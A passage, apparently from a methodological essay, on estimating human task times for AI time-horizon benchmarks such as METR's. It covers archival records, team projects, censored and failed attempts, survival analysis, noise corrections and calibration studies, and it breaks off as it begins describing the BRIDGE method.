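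The results are weak evidence. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true saving is likely larger. Some developers also had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If two agents work for an hour on two tasks while the developer checks on both, it isn't clear how much of that hour to count toward each task.

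Commissioned attempts sometimes involve AI assistance. Kwa and colleagues note that participants in RE-Bench could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore METR's pass mark. An AI system may then have to beat people who had help from an earlier one. A contractor who agrees to work without AI today may also be slower than they would have been in 2019. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

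Records from before AI assistants may therefore be the main source of human times for long tasks that people did without AI in their normal way of working. Recent logs can't replace them, even after removing the commits that AI tools have labeled. METR put the share of GitHub commits by Claude Code at about 4% in early 2026, but a developer who copies code from a chat window leaves no label.

Old records can overstate how long a task would take a person now. For example, a developer in 2012 may have spent two weeks writing a feature that a free library provides today. The evaluator can keep the task the same by giving the AI only the libraries available in 2012, but the AI may still know of better methods and of bugs in those libraries that people discovered later. The old libraries could also handicap a person hired today to check the baseline, since few people still use them. None of the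 studies described here measures the size of these effects.

### Ten people for a month

Ten people working full-time for a month put in about 1,670 person-hours. One person working for ten months would put in the same number of hours but might not finish the same project.

A team spends time on things that one person wouldn't need to do. Ten people form 45 pairs, and any pair may have to agree on how their parts fit together. Suppose each person spends 25 hours of the month in meetings and 30 hours learning the shared design. One person doing all the work would avoid the 250 hours of meetings and learn the design only once, saving another 270 hours. The total would fall from 1,670 hours to 1,150.

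But one person also lacks the team's combined expertise. If specialists in databases and graphic design did 500 of those hours, and one person would need twice as long for that part, the total rises again to 1,650 hours. The numbers are invented, but they show that the direction of the error depends on the team, so an evaluator can't correct a person-hour total without knowing who did what.

A long task must also consist of connected work. Since the team finished in a month, no chain of dependent steps can have taken longer than that. If the ten people built ten separate features, the project is closer to ten one-month tasks than to one ten-month task. Treating the total of 1,670 hours as the length of one task would then greatly overstate what the AI had done.

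In its announcement of Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic reports that in a codebase with 50 million lines, the model took a day to complete a migration that would otherwise have taken "a whole team over two months by hand". A team of five would work about 1,670 hours in two months, and a team of ten about 3,340. Migrations often consist of many similar changes in different files, so the longest connected piece of work may have been much shorter than either total.

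METR's own tasks are self-contained, and none involves working or competing with other people or AI agents. Kwa points out, however, that most human tasks that last months require collaboration. If an evaluator cuts one person's share out of a team project, the AI doesn't have to negotiate over an interface, wait for a colleague's decision or notice that someone else has changed the plan. The hours recorded for that share may include all of this, in which case they overstate how long the AI's task would take a person. Success on the task also doesn't show whether the AI could have handled the parts that the evaluator removed.

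Coordination probably makes tasks harder for AI systems than their length alone suggests. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, including real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these properties, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional property lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. The researchers chose properties that they expected to be hard for AI systems, and they tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the 8-point estimate may be too high for current models.

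Removing the team can also make the AI's task harder. The original worker could ask a colleague why a function existed and get an answer in two minutes, and the colleague's time may be missing from the worker's record. An AI with no one to ask might need hours to work it out from the code. An evaluator could have someone who knows the project answer the AI's questions, but would have to decide how much that person may reveal. METR has no tasks with repeated exchanges of this kind. Kwa therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with the feedback a manager would give a human employee.

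## Unfinished, failed and unrecorded work

The developer of the note-taking app finished her offline editing feature, so an evaluator can count her hours. Someone else might have started the same feature, got stuck on merging edits, and dropped it after 150 hours without leaving a trace in any public code. Archives mostly contain finished work, and people are more likely to finish when the work goes quickly, so archival times tend to underestimate how long the work takes. The error is probably larger for long projects, because people have more time to run out of money or interest.

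### Four filters

A past project can supply a human baseline only if someone started it, finished it and published it with usable records, and an evaluator can turn it into a task with a clear test of success. Each of these requirements excludes some kinds of work.

| Filter | What drops out | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Work that people expect to be slow, dull or beyond them | Times too short, because the people who start are the ones best placed to do the work |
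| Finishing | Attempts that went badly | Times too short |
| Publishing usable records | Private projects, early history, deleted attempts | Times usually too short, because failed approaches go missing |
| Becoming a testable task | Work that only a person can judge | Times unaffected, but AI systems probably do better than on other work of the same length, so horizons are too long |

Choices about which tasks to start can remove long ones from a sample, even if researchers time the rest correctly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares task times from METR's first trial, which had a two-hour guideline, with times for METR's own tasks. Developers in the trial forecast no more than six hours for any issue, and the longest took ten. Issues that took more than eight hours accounted for 10% of all hours worked in the trial, compared with 37% for METR's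 measured tasks.

In METR's second trial, some developers held back issues they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has eight issues that would take 2 hours each without AI and two that would take 20 hours each. If she holds back the two long ones, the average falls from 5.6 hours to 2.

Studies of public projects can filter out more work. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) started with 3,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and excluded 677 that seemed to have lost their early history, 338 with less than two years of activity and 53 that weren't software, leaving 1,932. Most public code is much less popular than these projects and probably less usable. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) notes that many public repositories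 hold code dumps or student homework.

A project history may omit failed work even when it looks complete. If the developer of the note-taking app deletes the branch with her abandoned merging method before she publishes the code, 22 of her hours disappear from the log. An evaluator would then count 68 hours for a task that took her 90.

The need for tests affects the AI side of the comparison. Thomas Kwa points out in a METR note that anything a computer can grade can also become a training exercise for AI, and that developers train their models extensively on such exercises. The old projects that are easiest to turn into tests are therefore also the most similar to the models' training. Evaluators also filter their own tasks. Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 of the single-step software actions and dropped five that more than one person had failed. This probably removed some unfair questions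 but may also have removed some that were merely hard.

### How stopping shortens the average

Suppose many equally qualified people attempt the same project, and the time each would need to finish it follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 100 hours and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm. About two thirds of them would need between 37 and 272 hours. Suppose also that anyone who hasn't finished by 150 hours stops then.

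The share who finish is Φ(ln(150/100)) = Φ(0.405), or about 66%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With φ(z) for the height of the normal curve at z, the geometric mean of the finishers' times is

100 × exp(−φ(0.405)/Φ(0.405)) = 100 × exp(−0.559) ≈ 57 hours

In a log-normal distribution, the geometric mean of everyone's times equals the median, so the correct task length is 100 hours. The estimate from an archive of only the finished projects would be little more than half that.

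An evaluator who knows about the people who stopped can recover the median by treating them as censored attempts. Out of 100 people, 66 finish, and the 50th to finish takes about 100 hours, which is roughly the median. The other 34 would all have needed more than 150 hours, and how much more doesn't affect the median.

If everyone stops at 60 hours, only about 30% finish, and the evaluator has to assume a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution. In this example, 11.4% of people finish within 30 hours and 30.5% within 60. If completion times are log-normal, 30 and 60 hours lie 1.204 and 0.511 standard deviations below the median on a log scale. Doubling the time therefore covers 0.693 standard deviations, and since ln 2 is also 0.693, the standard deviation of log time is 1. The median is then 60 × e^0.511, or 100 hours. With real data this estimate could be badly wrong, because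 a distribution that looks log-normal up to 60 hours may have a different tail.

People usually stop at different times. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, handles this by counting only the people still working at each finish. In the earlier example, two of the four contractors succeeded, after 4 and 6.25 hours, one gave up after 2, and one ran out of paid time at 8. At 4 hours, one of the three people still working succeeds, so the estimated share of unfinished attempts falls to two thirds. At 6.25 hours, one of the remaining two succeeds, and the share falls to one third. The estimated median is therefore 6.25 hours, when the share drops below one half, compared with 5 hours using METR's method.

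### When censoring gives the wrong answer

Survival analysis assumes that people who stop at a given moment would have needed as long, on average, as those who carry on. People who leave for a new job or get bored regardless of progress don't bias the estimate, because those who stay are representative of them. But people often quit because they can tell that they are far from finished. Suppose everyone who would need more than 100 hours realizes this after 20 hours and gives up. Survival analysis assumes they would have been as fast as those who stayed, and gives a median of 53 hours.

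The opposite error occurs when people fail for reasons unrelated to how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose that, for every two qualified people, one person without the necessary expertise also tries and works without success until the 150-hour limit. Recording that attempt as "more than 150 hours" is correct, but it makes the task look longer than it is for qualified people, whose true median is 100 hours in every row of this table.

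| Who stops, and when | Share who finish | Geometric mean of finishers | Median with censored attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at 150 hours | 66% | 57 hours | 100 hours |
| Everyone, at 60 hours | 30% | 32 hours | 100 hours, if the times are log-normal |
| The slower half, at 20 hours | 50% | 45 hours | 53 hours |
| Everyone, at 150 hours, with a third of them unqualified | 44% | 57 hours | More than 150 hours |

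Real failures are often a mix of different kinds. In a set of puzzles that people solve by editing a grid, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found both short failures with few edits and long failures with many. Failed attempts took about as long on average as successful ones, so the average alone would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of failure. An evaluator who knows only that an attempt failed can't tell which row of the table applies.

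### How often people leave work unfinished

Estimates of the share of open-source projects that are abandoned range from 15% to 64%, depending on the projects and the definition. At the high end, Malviya Thakur and colleagues classified 11,631 of 18,247 scientific software projects as abandoned because they had no commits for six months. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites findings that more than half of 1,127 projects from four software ecosystems became inactive within four years, but that only 15% of widely used packages in the npm package collection were abandoned within six years. Avelino and colleagues found that 16% of the popular projects they studied had lost all their main developers, and that 41% of those later attracted new ones.

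The number of projects counted as abandoned depends heavily on the cutoff for inactivity. When Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) raised the cutoff from one month to 36 in *Beyond the Grave*, the number of abandoned scientific projects fell from 18,030 to 8,010. Developers also often return after long gaps. In the data from Avelino and colleagues, 41% of main developers had at some point returned after more than six months without a commit, and 18% had returned after more than a year.

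Activity on a project can also stop because the work is done. For *Beyond the Grave*, student coders examined 750 scientific projects that had become inactive and later resumed. They couldn't determine why activity had stopped in 52.5% of cases. Of the rest, 156 projects had paused after completing a feature or reaching a milestone, and 29 after producing a research result. These were relatively popular projects that resumed, so the proportions may differ among those that never did. Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, surveyed the maintainers of 104 popular projects that had been officially retired and grouped their explanations into nine reasons.

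None of these abandonment rates can therefore serve as the share of unfinished attempts in the calculation above. The survival curves in such studies measure how long people keep working on a project, not how long they need to complete it. One study cited by Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues found a median lifespan of 15 days for repositories in computational science. Many of those may be scripts that someone uploaded with a paper and had no reason to change.

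Pull requests suit this purpose better because each has a recorded outcome. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects merged 78.9% of 199,343 pull requests by people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied fixes for slow software, found a rate of 79% among the human pull requests in its matched sample that were no longer open.

If the 21% of pull requests that projects didn't merge were the slowest attempts, and times varied as much as in the 100-hour example, the geometric mean of the rest would be 69 hours. If rejection had nothing to do with the time needed, it would cause no error. The true error is probably between the two, which is small compared with the other errors in archival times. But people open a pull request only once they have something to propose, so neither the 79% nor the 21% includes work that people gave up earlier.

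An unmerged pull request may also contain finished work. According to *On Wasted Contributions* (2021), a study of ten popular projects, common reasons contributors abandon pull requests include trouble with reviewers' comments and failed automatic checks, but also maintainers who never review the work.

A merge may show only that the author had permission to merge. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the odds of a merge were about 219 times higher for people who merged their own work. In one project covered by *Merged, Not Measured*, 152 of 162 human pull requests were merged, but someone other than the author approved only 17 of the 162.

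Open pull requests are censored too, and leaving them out changes the results. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) counted 1,993 fixes by GitHub's coding agent, of which projects had merged 845, closed 713 and left 435 open. The merge rate is 42% with the open fixes included and 54% without them. Leaving out open work raises the merge rate for humans in the same way, and long projects are more likely to still be open when a researcher collects the data.

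### METR's failed attempts

Commissioned attempts have the same problem when evaluators use only the successes, as METR does. Only about half of the longer attempts in its original data succeeded. Tadepalli reports a 61% success rate for the full HCAST suite, with at least one success on 110 of 189 tasks.

Tasks that nobody completed have no measured time, so excluding failures removes whole tasks as well as slow attempts. According to Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite have an expert's estimate instead, for example because too few people succeeded. Tadepalli removed those tasks and the single-step actions, which left 96. Three quarters took less than 1.3 hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours.

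Kwa and colleagues ignored failures because they would have needed many more attempts per task to work out how the chance of success grows with time. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom or the pay scheme. They accept that ignoring failures creates a worse bias if people failed for reasons that would also affect an AI, as on a task that requires guessing. Kwa has since confirmed that survival analysis would increase the estimated task lengths.

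One person who wrote a task for METR found this unconvincing. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours with one that takes them 1 to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. Under an eight-hour limit, successful times on both tasks range from 1 to 8 hours, with a geometric mean of about 4. Without the limit, the median times would be 5.5 and 50.5 hours. The success rates also differ, at 78% and 7%, but METR's averages don't use them. With four attempts, the longer task has about a one in four chance of getting a measured time, and that time will be far too short.

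The contributor trusts METR's estimates even less. No paid participant completed the contributor's own task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If measured times are too short and estimated times too long, progress will look too fast once AI systems move from the measured tasks to the estimated ones.

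When the contributor removed the tasks with estimated times, the trend hardly changed, perhaps because the AI systems of early 2025 almost never completed those tasks. This result is no longer reassuring, because horizons now extend into the range where most times are estimates. One of METR's authors replied that METR had already spent over $150,000 on human attempts and would have liked measured times for every task.

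I think METR's choice was reasonable for a pay scheme that encouraged people to quit, but METR should publish the success rate next to each task length. The data should distinguish a task that all four people finished in about 4 hours from one that only one of four finished in 4 hours.

### Giving people a time horizon

Counting every failure against the participants gives them a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which is equally odd. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extends the curve behind that figure to longer tasks. The curve is flatter than those of AI systems, with a slope β of about 0.55, and predicts that people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. The post gives about 3% for one-month tasks, which matches the curve at 730 hours, a full month including nights and weekends. At 167 hours, a working month, the curve gives about 7%.

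Professionals who do month-long projects for a living surely finish more than the 7% that the curve predicts. The curve counts people who quit early for a better-paid task as failures, and it extends far beyond the longest task anyone attempted.

The post nevertheless argues for comparing AI systems with human success rates at each task length, because a fixed 50% threshold is unrelated to what people achieve. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes was longer than the participants', but they were more reliable on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 matched or beat them at practically every length. That result depends largely on why METR's participants failed. If better-motivated people had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5 would have been more reliable than them only on tasks of up to 36 minutes.

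### Which records keep the failures

An evaluator who commissions attempts can ask people who fail why they stopped. For every unsuccessful attempt, the evaluator should record the active hours, the reason for stopping and how much of the work was done. The evaluator can then treat attempts that reach the time limit as censored and set aside those by people who turned out to lack the expertise. Keeping this information with each task length would also help later researchers, since Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that some conclusions drawn from METR's newer data depend on how the human times were obtained.

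Most archives don't offer this opportunity, but some keep at least part of the failed work. A pull request closed without being merged usually keeps its commits, so an evaluator can apply the session method to it just as they would to a merged one. The discussion often shows whether the author gave up or a maintainer lost interest. Comparing estimates for merged and unmerged pull requests in the same project would show whether the unmerged ones took longer.

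Competition platforms can record everyone who opens a problem, including those who never solve it. If a team in a hacking contest launches a challenge but hasn't solved it by the end, its attempt is censored. The public results usually list only the solvers, so the evaluator would have to ask the organizers for the rest. The time since launch would still overstate the work of a team that looked at the challenge for five minutes and moved on.

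Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they collect data, so the registry has an entry even if nobody completes the study. A registry can therefore show what share of similar projects people finished. Each entry also gives a start date and a description of the intended work, both useful for defining a task, but it rarely includes the hours worked, which have to come from another source.

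Company time sheets may be the best source, because workers log hours before anyone knows whether the task will succeed. A ticket cancelled after 60 logged hours is a censored attempt with a measured time. The evaluator would need to check why it was cancelled, since the censoring is harmless if the client changed their mind but not if the developer was making no progress.

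## Measuring and correcting the error in archival times

Archival times contain several kinds of error, but they may still be useful, since the human times in METR's suite are inexact too. For a long task, the usual alternative is a researcher's estimate, so an archival time is worth using if it is at least as accurate as that estimate.

### How accurate the current times are

In a March 2026 analysis, METR measured the scatter in its own human times. It compared different people's successful attempts at the same task, and it compared researchers' estimates with the times of people who completed the task afterwards. About 80% of single commissioned attempts were within roughly 3 times the true task length in either direction, and 80% of estimates were within 4 times. (METR had to treat the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the true length.)

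These factors come from errors on a log scale. If you divide each time by the true length and take the natural logarithm, the results have a standard deviation of 0.78 for attempts and 1.05 for estimates. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the factors are

e^(1.28 × 0.78) ≈ 2.7 for an attempt

e^(1.28 × 1.05) ≈ 3.8 for an estimate

Averaging several attempts reduces the error. With four successful attempts, the standard deviation halves to 0.39, and 80% of the averages are within 1.65 times the true length. An attempt and an estimate can also be combined. If their errors are independent and each gets a weight in proportion to 1 over its squared standard deviation, the combined error is

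1 / √(1/0.78² + 1/1.05²) ≈ 0.63

The attempt gets 64% of the weight. If it took 10 hours and the estimate is 20 hours, the combined length is 12.8 hours. Combining the two helps much less if their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the estimator had seen how long the attempt took, the combined error is 0.75, hardly smaller than the error of the attempt alone.

An archival time usually describes one person's work, so even with perfectly recorded hours, its error would be about 0.78 if people in archives vary as much as METR's contractors. If recovering the hours from a log adds an independent error of 0.5, the total error is √(0.78² + 0.5²), or 0.93, which is slightly better than a researcher's estimate. Combining the archival time with an estimate by someone who hasn't seen it reduces the error to 0.69, which is better than one commissioned attempt. The archival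 time would be worse than the researcher's estimate only if the error from recovering the hours exceeded 0.70, at which point 80% of the recovered times would be within a factor of about 2.5 of the true hours.

This standard may be too strict for long tasks. METR could test its estimates only on tasks that someone had completed, and few of those took more than eight hours. Estimates for tasks that take several weeks may well be worse. But the calculation assumes that an archive's errors are random, rather than consistently too long or too short.

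Even a difference in averaging conventions can create such a tendency. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would make METR's task lengths about 25% longer. An archive that reports ordinary averages would differ from METR's scale by a similar amount, even if every recorded hour were correct.

### Why the longest listed tasks tend to be overestimates

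Suppose a suite contains 100 tasks that take 8 hours and 10 that take 32. The estimates are right for 80% of each group, four times too long for 10% and four times too short for the other 10%. The suite will then list 18 tasks at 32 hours, of which 8 really take that long and 10 take 8 hours. It will also list one task at 128 hours that really takes 32. Even though the estimators had no bias, 11 of the 19 tasks listed at 32 hours or more are overestimates.

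For this reason, METR thinks the time estimates for most of its longest tasks are likely to be too high. An evaluator who searches an archive for the projects with the most recorded hours will select overestimates in the same way. It is safer to choose projects by what people had to build and look at the hours afterwards.

Random errors also make the fitted success curve too flat. They put some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones, so an AI system's success seems to fall more slowly with task length than it does. For a system near the top of the suite, this tends to make the 50% time horizon too long. The 80% horizon tends to come out too short.

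METR can't remove the errors in its task lengths, so it added more to estimate their effect. At each of several noise levels, it made 200 copies of the data with randomly altered task lengths and recalculated the horizons. It then fitted a trend to how the horizon changed with noise and extended it back to estimate the horizon with no error. This lowered the estimated 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes.

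The correction is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes increased it by 150%. METR could not rule out a true correction from zero to 60%. In a simpler check, METR reduced every task length above eight hours to eight hours, which lowered recent systems' horizons by 10–15%.

In January, Kwa had written that adding random noise to the human times had little effect on the results. This is compatible with the simulation, which also found little effect on 50% horizons for systems before Claude Opus 4.5. Those systems' horizons were far enough below the top of the suite that tasks on both sides constrained the fitted curve. Archival times would mostly be used for the longest tasks, where the newest systems' horizons lie and random errors have the largest effect.

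One remedy is to fit the same slope for every AI system. With a common slope, METR's noise correction for Opus 4.6 was only 6%, and the corrected horizon was 7 hours 51 minutes, close to the other corrected figure. The common slope also predicted results on unseen task families better than separate slopes did.

### Errors that grow with length

Many archival errors affect all records in the same direction. Suppose that the recorded length r of a task depends on its true length t as follows:

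r = A × t^b

A is a constant factor, and b determines whether the proportional error grows with task length. If A = 2 and b = 1, every recorded time is double the true one. If b is above 1, long tasks look too long relative to short ones.

The success curve from the first section is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Solving the formula above for t gives t = (r/A)^(1/b). Substituting this into the curve gives

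p = 1 / (1 + (r / (A × h^b))^(β/b))

This is the same kind of curve, with a horizon of A × h^b and a slope of β/b. If the true horizon doubles, the apparent one grows by a factor of 2^b, so the apparent doubling time is the true doubling time divided by b. The constant A multiplies every apparent horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the doubling time.

Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If b were 1.2, a true doubling time of 3.6 months would appear as 3.0. A small error can produce a b of 1.2 if the tasks cover a narrow range. For example, if recorded times are correct for one-hour tasks but rise gradually to twice the true time for 30-hour tasks, b = 1 + ln 2 / ln 30, or about 1.2. If the same error builds up over a 10,000-fold range, b is only 1.08 and the apparent doubling time is 3.3 months. Kwa defended METR's long-run trend on these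 grounds, since its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000. The same error would distort a trend through only the newest systems much more, because their tasks cover a narrower range.

Errors in archives push b in both directions. Maintainers are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers on small fixes but probably have a smaller advantage on long projects, so their uncorrected hours would make b larger than 1. Failures missing from the archive can make b smaller than 1. In the earlier example of people who stop at 150 hours, 100-hour projects appear to take 57 hours. If the times for 10-hour projects are correct, b is about 0.76, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would appear as 4.8 months. An archive with both problems might show the right trend, but only by chance.

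### The reanalysis of November 2026

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, an error shared by all tasks moved horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 but always changed the doubling time by less than 10%. METR's standard deviation of 0.78 implies nearly the same factor (e^0.78 ≈ 2.2).

Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, while METR's noise correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. Applying both corrections would put that horizon between 9.8 and 11.2 hours, not far below the original 12. This is a rough calculation, because the two analyses used different methods and neither tested the corrections together. But an evaluator who applies only one correction could make the horizon less accurate.

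The doubling time stayed stable under the errors that ErnestScribbler tested, but ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, which would cause an error that grows with task length. If the contractors on 10-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those on six-minute tasks, b would be 0.91, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would appear as 3.9. Archives could easily have a larger error of this kind, because the people who take on long projects are often those who know the code best.

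### A false bend in the trend

An evaluator might save effort by using measured times for short tasks and archival times only for long ones. This can create a sudden change in the trend even if the archival error is a constant factor. In the table, the true horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Tasks of up to 8 hours have correct times, while the archival times for longer tasks are either double or half the true length.

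| Months | True horizon | Apparent horizon if long tasks' times are doubled | Apparent horizon if they are halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 3.6 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 7.2 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 10.8 | 16 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| 14.4 | 32 hours | 64 hours | 16 hours |

In the third column, the pace of progress seems to double just as AI systems reach the archival tasks. In the fourth, progress seems to stop for 3.6 months. In both cases the old pace then returns. Curves fitted to real data use tasks of many lengths, so the jump would be spread over several AI systems and look more like a gradual bend.

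A systematic error in METR's estimates for its longer tasks could also make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Kwa credits this point to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

Even a small bend in the trend could change a forecast. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. An error in the times for a few long tasks might make the wrong trend fit best.

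An evaluator can detect a false bend in the trend only if the two kinds of human time cover some of the same task lengths. The evaluator should collect archival times for some short tasks and commission attempts at some long ones, then check whether the trend changes when only one kind of time is used.

### A calibration study

The most direct way to correct an archive's times is to pay people to repeat some of its tasks. The evaluator first chooses one rule for recovering hours, such as a session cutoff and a lead-in, and applies it to every record. The evaluator then sorts the tasks by recorded length and picks some at random from each part of the range, because picking the ones that look easiest to repeat would make the archive seem more accurate than it is. People new to the projects then attempt the chosen tasks with the same instructions and tests as the AI systems.

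The evaluator fits a line that predicts measured time from recorded time:

log(measured hours) = a + c × log(recorded hours)

For example, with a = 0.9 and c = 0.8, a recorded time of 5 hours becomes 8.9 hours, and 20 hours becomes 27. The evaluator uses these corrected lengths for every task that nobody repeated. Predicting measured times from recorded ones, instead of the reverse, also corrects for the longest records' tendency to be overestimates. If that tendency is strong, c will be below 1 even in an archive with no systematic error. The evaluator should therefore not reuse the line for another archive, or for tasks chosen from the same archive in a different way.

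Suppose the evaluator has people repeat 40 tasks once each, with recorded lengths spaced evenly on a log scale from 4 to 40 hours. If the repeats take about as long as the recorded times, they require about 630 hours of work, or $75,000 at $119 an hour. Four attempts at a single 160-hour task would cost roughly the same.

If the archival times have the error of 0.93 calculated above and the attempts have an error of 0.78, the line would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 in the middle of the range, with 95% confidence. But c would be uncertain by almost 0.6 in either direction. If every human time came from this archive, a trend that seemed to double every 3.6 months could be doubling every 2.3 months or every 8.4 months. A study of this size can therefore correct the overall level of an archive's times reasonably well, but to estimate a doubling time, the evaluator would also need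 many measured times from other tasks.

Two attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost about the same, but the uncertainty would be about a quarter larger, because each archival record has its own error and the study would sample fewer records. It would still be sensible to have two people attempt a few of the tasks, to separate differences between people from errors in the records.

These figures assume that every attempt succeeds. In METR's experience, only about half of the longer attempts succeed, so a real study would need a larger budget or would give a less certain result. The evaluator should include the failures as censored attempts instead of dropping them. Otherwise the commissioned times will have the same bias towards fast work as the archive, and comparing the two won't reveal it.

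The uncalibrated tasks also need wider intervals. METR computes its intervals by resampling. In each round, an evaluator could also draw one plausible line from the calibration study, apply it to all the uncalibrated tasks, and add a separate random error to each. Every task has to use the same line within a round, because if each had its own, errors in the line would average out across tasks and the intervals would be too narrow.

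### From days to weeks

The calibration becomes much less certain beyond the longest repeated task. In the example, the line is uncertain by a factor of 4.5 at 160 hours. Adding one attempt at each of four 160-hour tasks would cut this factor to 2.6 but double the cost of the study. A cheaper partial check is to fit the line to tasks of up to 15 hours and see how well it predicts the times for tasks of 15 to 40 hours.

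Evaluators will need such long tasks soon. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach 160 hours about nine months later.

Both calculations at 160 hours assume that the line stays straight, but it may not, because newcomers gradually catch up with maintainers and people abandon more of their long projects. The link between human time and difficulty for AI could also change. Nguyen and Fithian described this link with a flexible curve in their October 2026 study of METR's data, and found no reason to expect it to stay nearly straight beyond the current tasks, which take at most 30 hours. The curve is already almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller step for AI than increasing it from 30 minutes to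 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An evaluator can't tell from AI results alone whether this link has changed or the archive is wrong. Suppose AI systems succeed equally often on tasks recorded at 40 hours and at 160. Tasks that take people 160 hours may be no harder for AI than tasks that take 40, or the tasks recorded at 160 hours may really take people 40. The evaluator would have to pay people to attempt some of the longer tasks to find out.

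Nguyen and Fithian give a checklist for judging measures such as human time, and some of its questions are hard to answer for archival times. One is whether the measure has the same objective meaning for every task. A suite that combines newcomers' timed attempts, maintainers' logged hours and sessions inferred from commits doesn't meet this condition until someone converts them to a common scale. In their analysis, Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's times meet it.

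Cotra doubts that the hours of one person working alone are the right measure for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among people, but a team can usually divide up a month of work, and most software projects that take many person-months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks. If so, an AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on much larger projects. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

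Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. Archives record calendar time far better than active hours, but most recorded projects had few people and many interruptions, while the proposal concerns a team large enough to do everything possible in parallel. A project that took three volunteers a year might take such a team two weeks. To estimate the large team's time, an evaluator would have to work out which parts of the project depended on one another, which can't be determined from the dates alone.

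### How medicine uses old patients as controls

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare a new treatment with patients from an earlier study. Using these patients, called historical controls, saves money and lets more of the new patients receive the new treatment. But historical controls may differ from the new patients in ways that nobody recorded. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set out six conditions for using them alongside newly randomized controls. Each condition has a fairly close equivalent for archival tasks.

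| Pocock's condition | Equivalent for an archival task |
|---|---|
| The old patients received the same standard treatment | The original workers had the same instructions, tools and starting code |
| They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements | The project is recent and meets the rules for choosing evaluation tasks |
| Doctors evaluated the results in the same way | The original result passes the tests that the AI has to pass |
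| The patients had similar important characteristics | The workers had similar skill and familiarity with the code |
| The same organization and largely the same investigators ran both studies | The same team logged its hours in the same way |
| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | The records include failures, and nobody used AI |

Few archives would meet all six conditions. Two of them also conflict, because recent software projects are the most likely to have involved AI tools.

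Pocock also proposed a way to give imperfect historical controls less weight. His method treats the difference between old and new patients as unknown and adds its likely size to the uncertainty. Including more old patients reduces the random error but not this added uncertainty.

Suppose an archive has 500 records of teams moving similar programs to a new database library. If the records vary by 0.93 on the log scale, the random error in their average is only 0.04. But if the whole archive could plausibly be off by a factor of 1.5, or 0.4 on the log scale, the total error is still 0.40, and ten thousand more records would barely reduce it. The average of four commissioned attempts, with an error of 0.78 each, would be just as accurate.

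Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described another method, the power prior, in 2000. In its simplest form, each patient from an earlier study counts as a fixed fraction of a new patient. With a weight of one fifth, the 500 records would count as 100, and their average would have as much influence as about 70 commissioned attempts. Pocock's method suits archives better, because even a very large archive can have a large error that its records share.

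Some newer methods automatically give old data less weight than new data when the two disagree, but these methods work poorly when the new data are sparse. The calibration study with 40 tasks could determine the archive's overall level only to within a factor of 1.5, so a systematic error of 20% could easily go undetected.

### Inferring human time from AI success

BRIDGE, the method by which Liu and colleagues infer human times from AI results, uses this model of the chance that an AI system solves a task:

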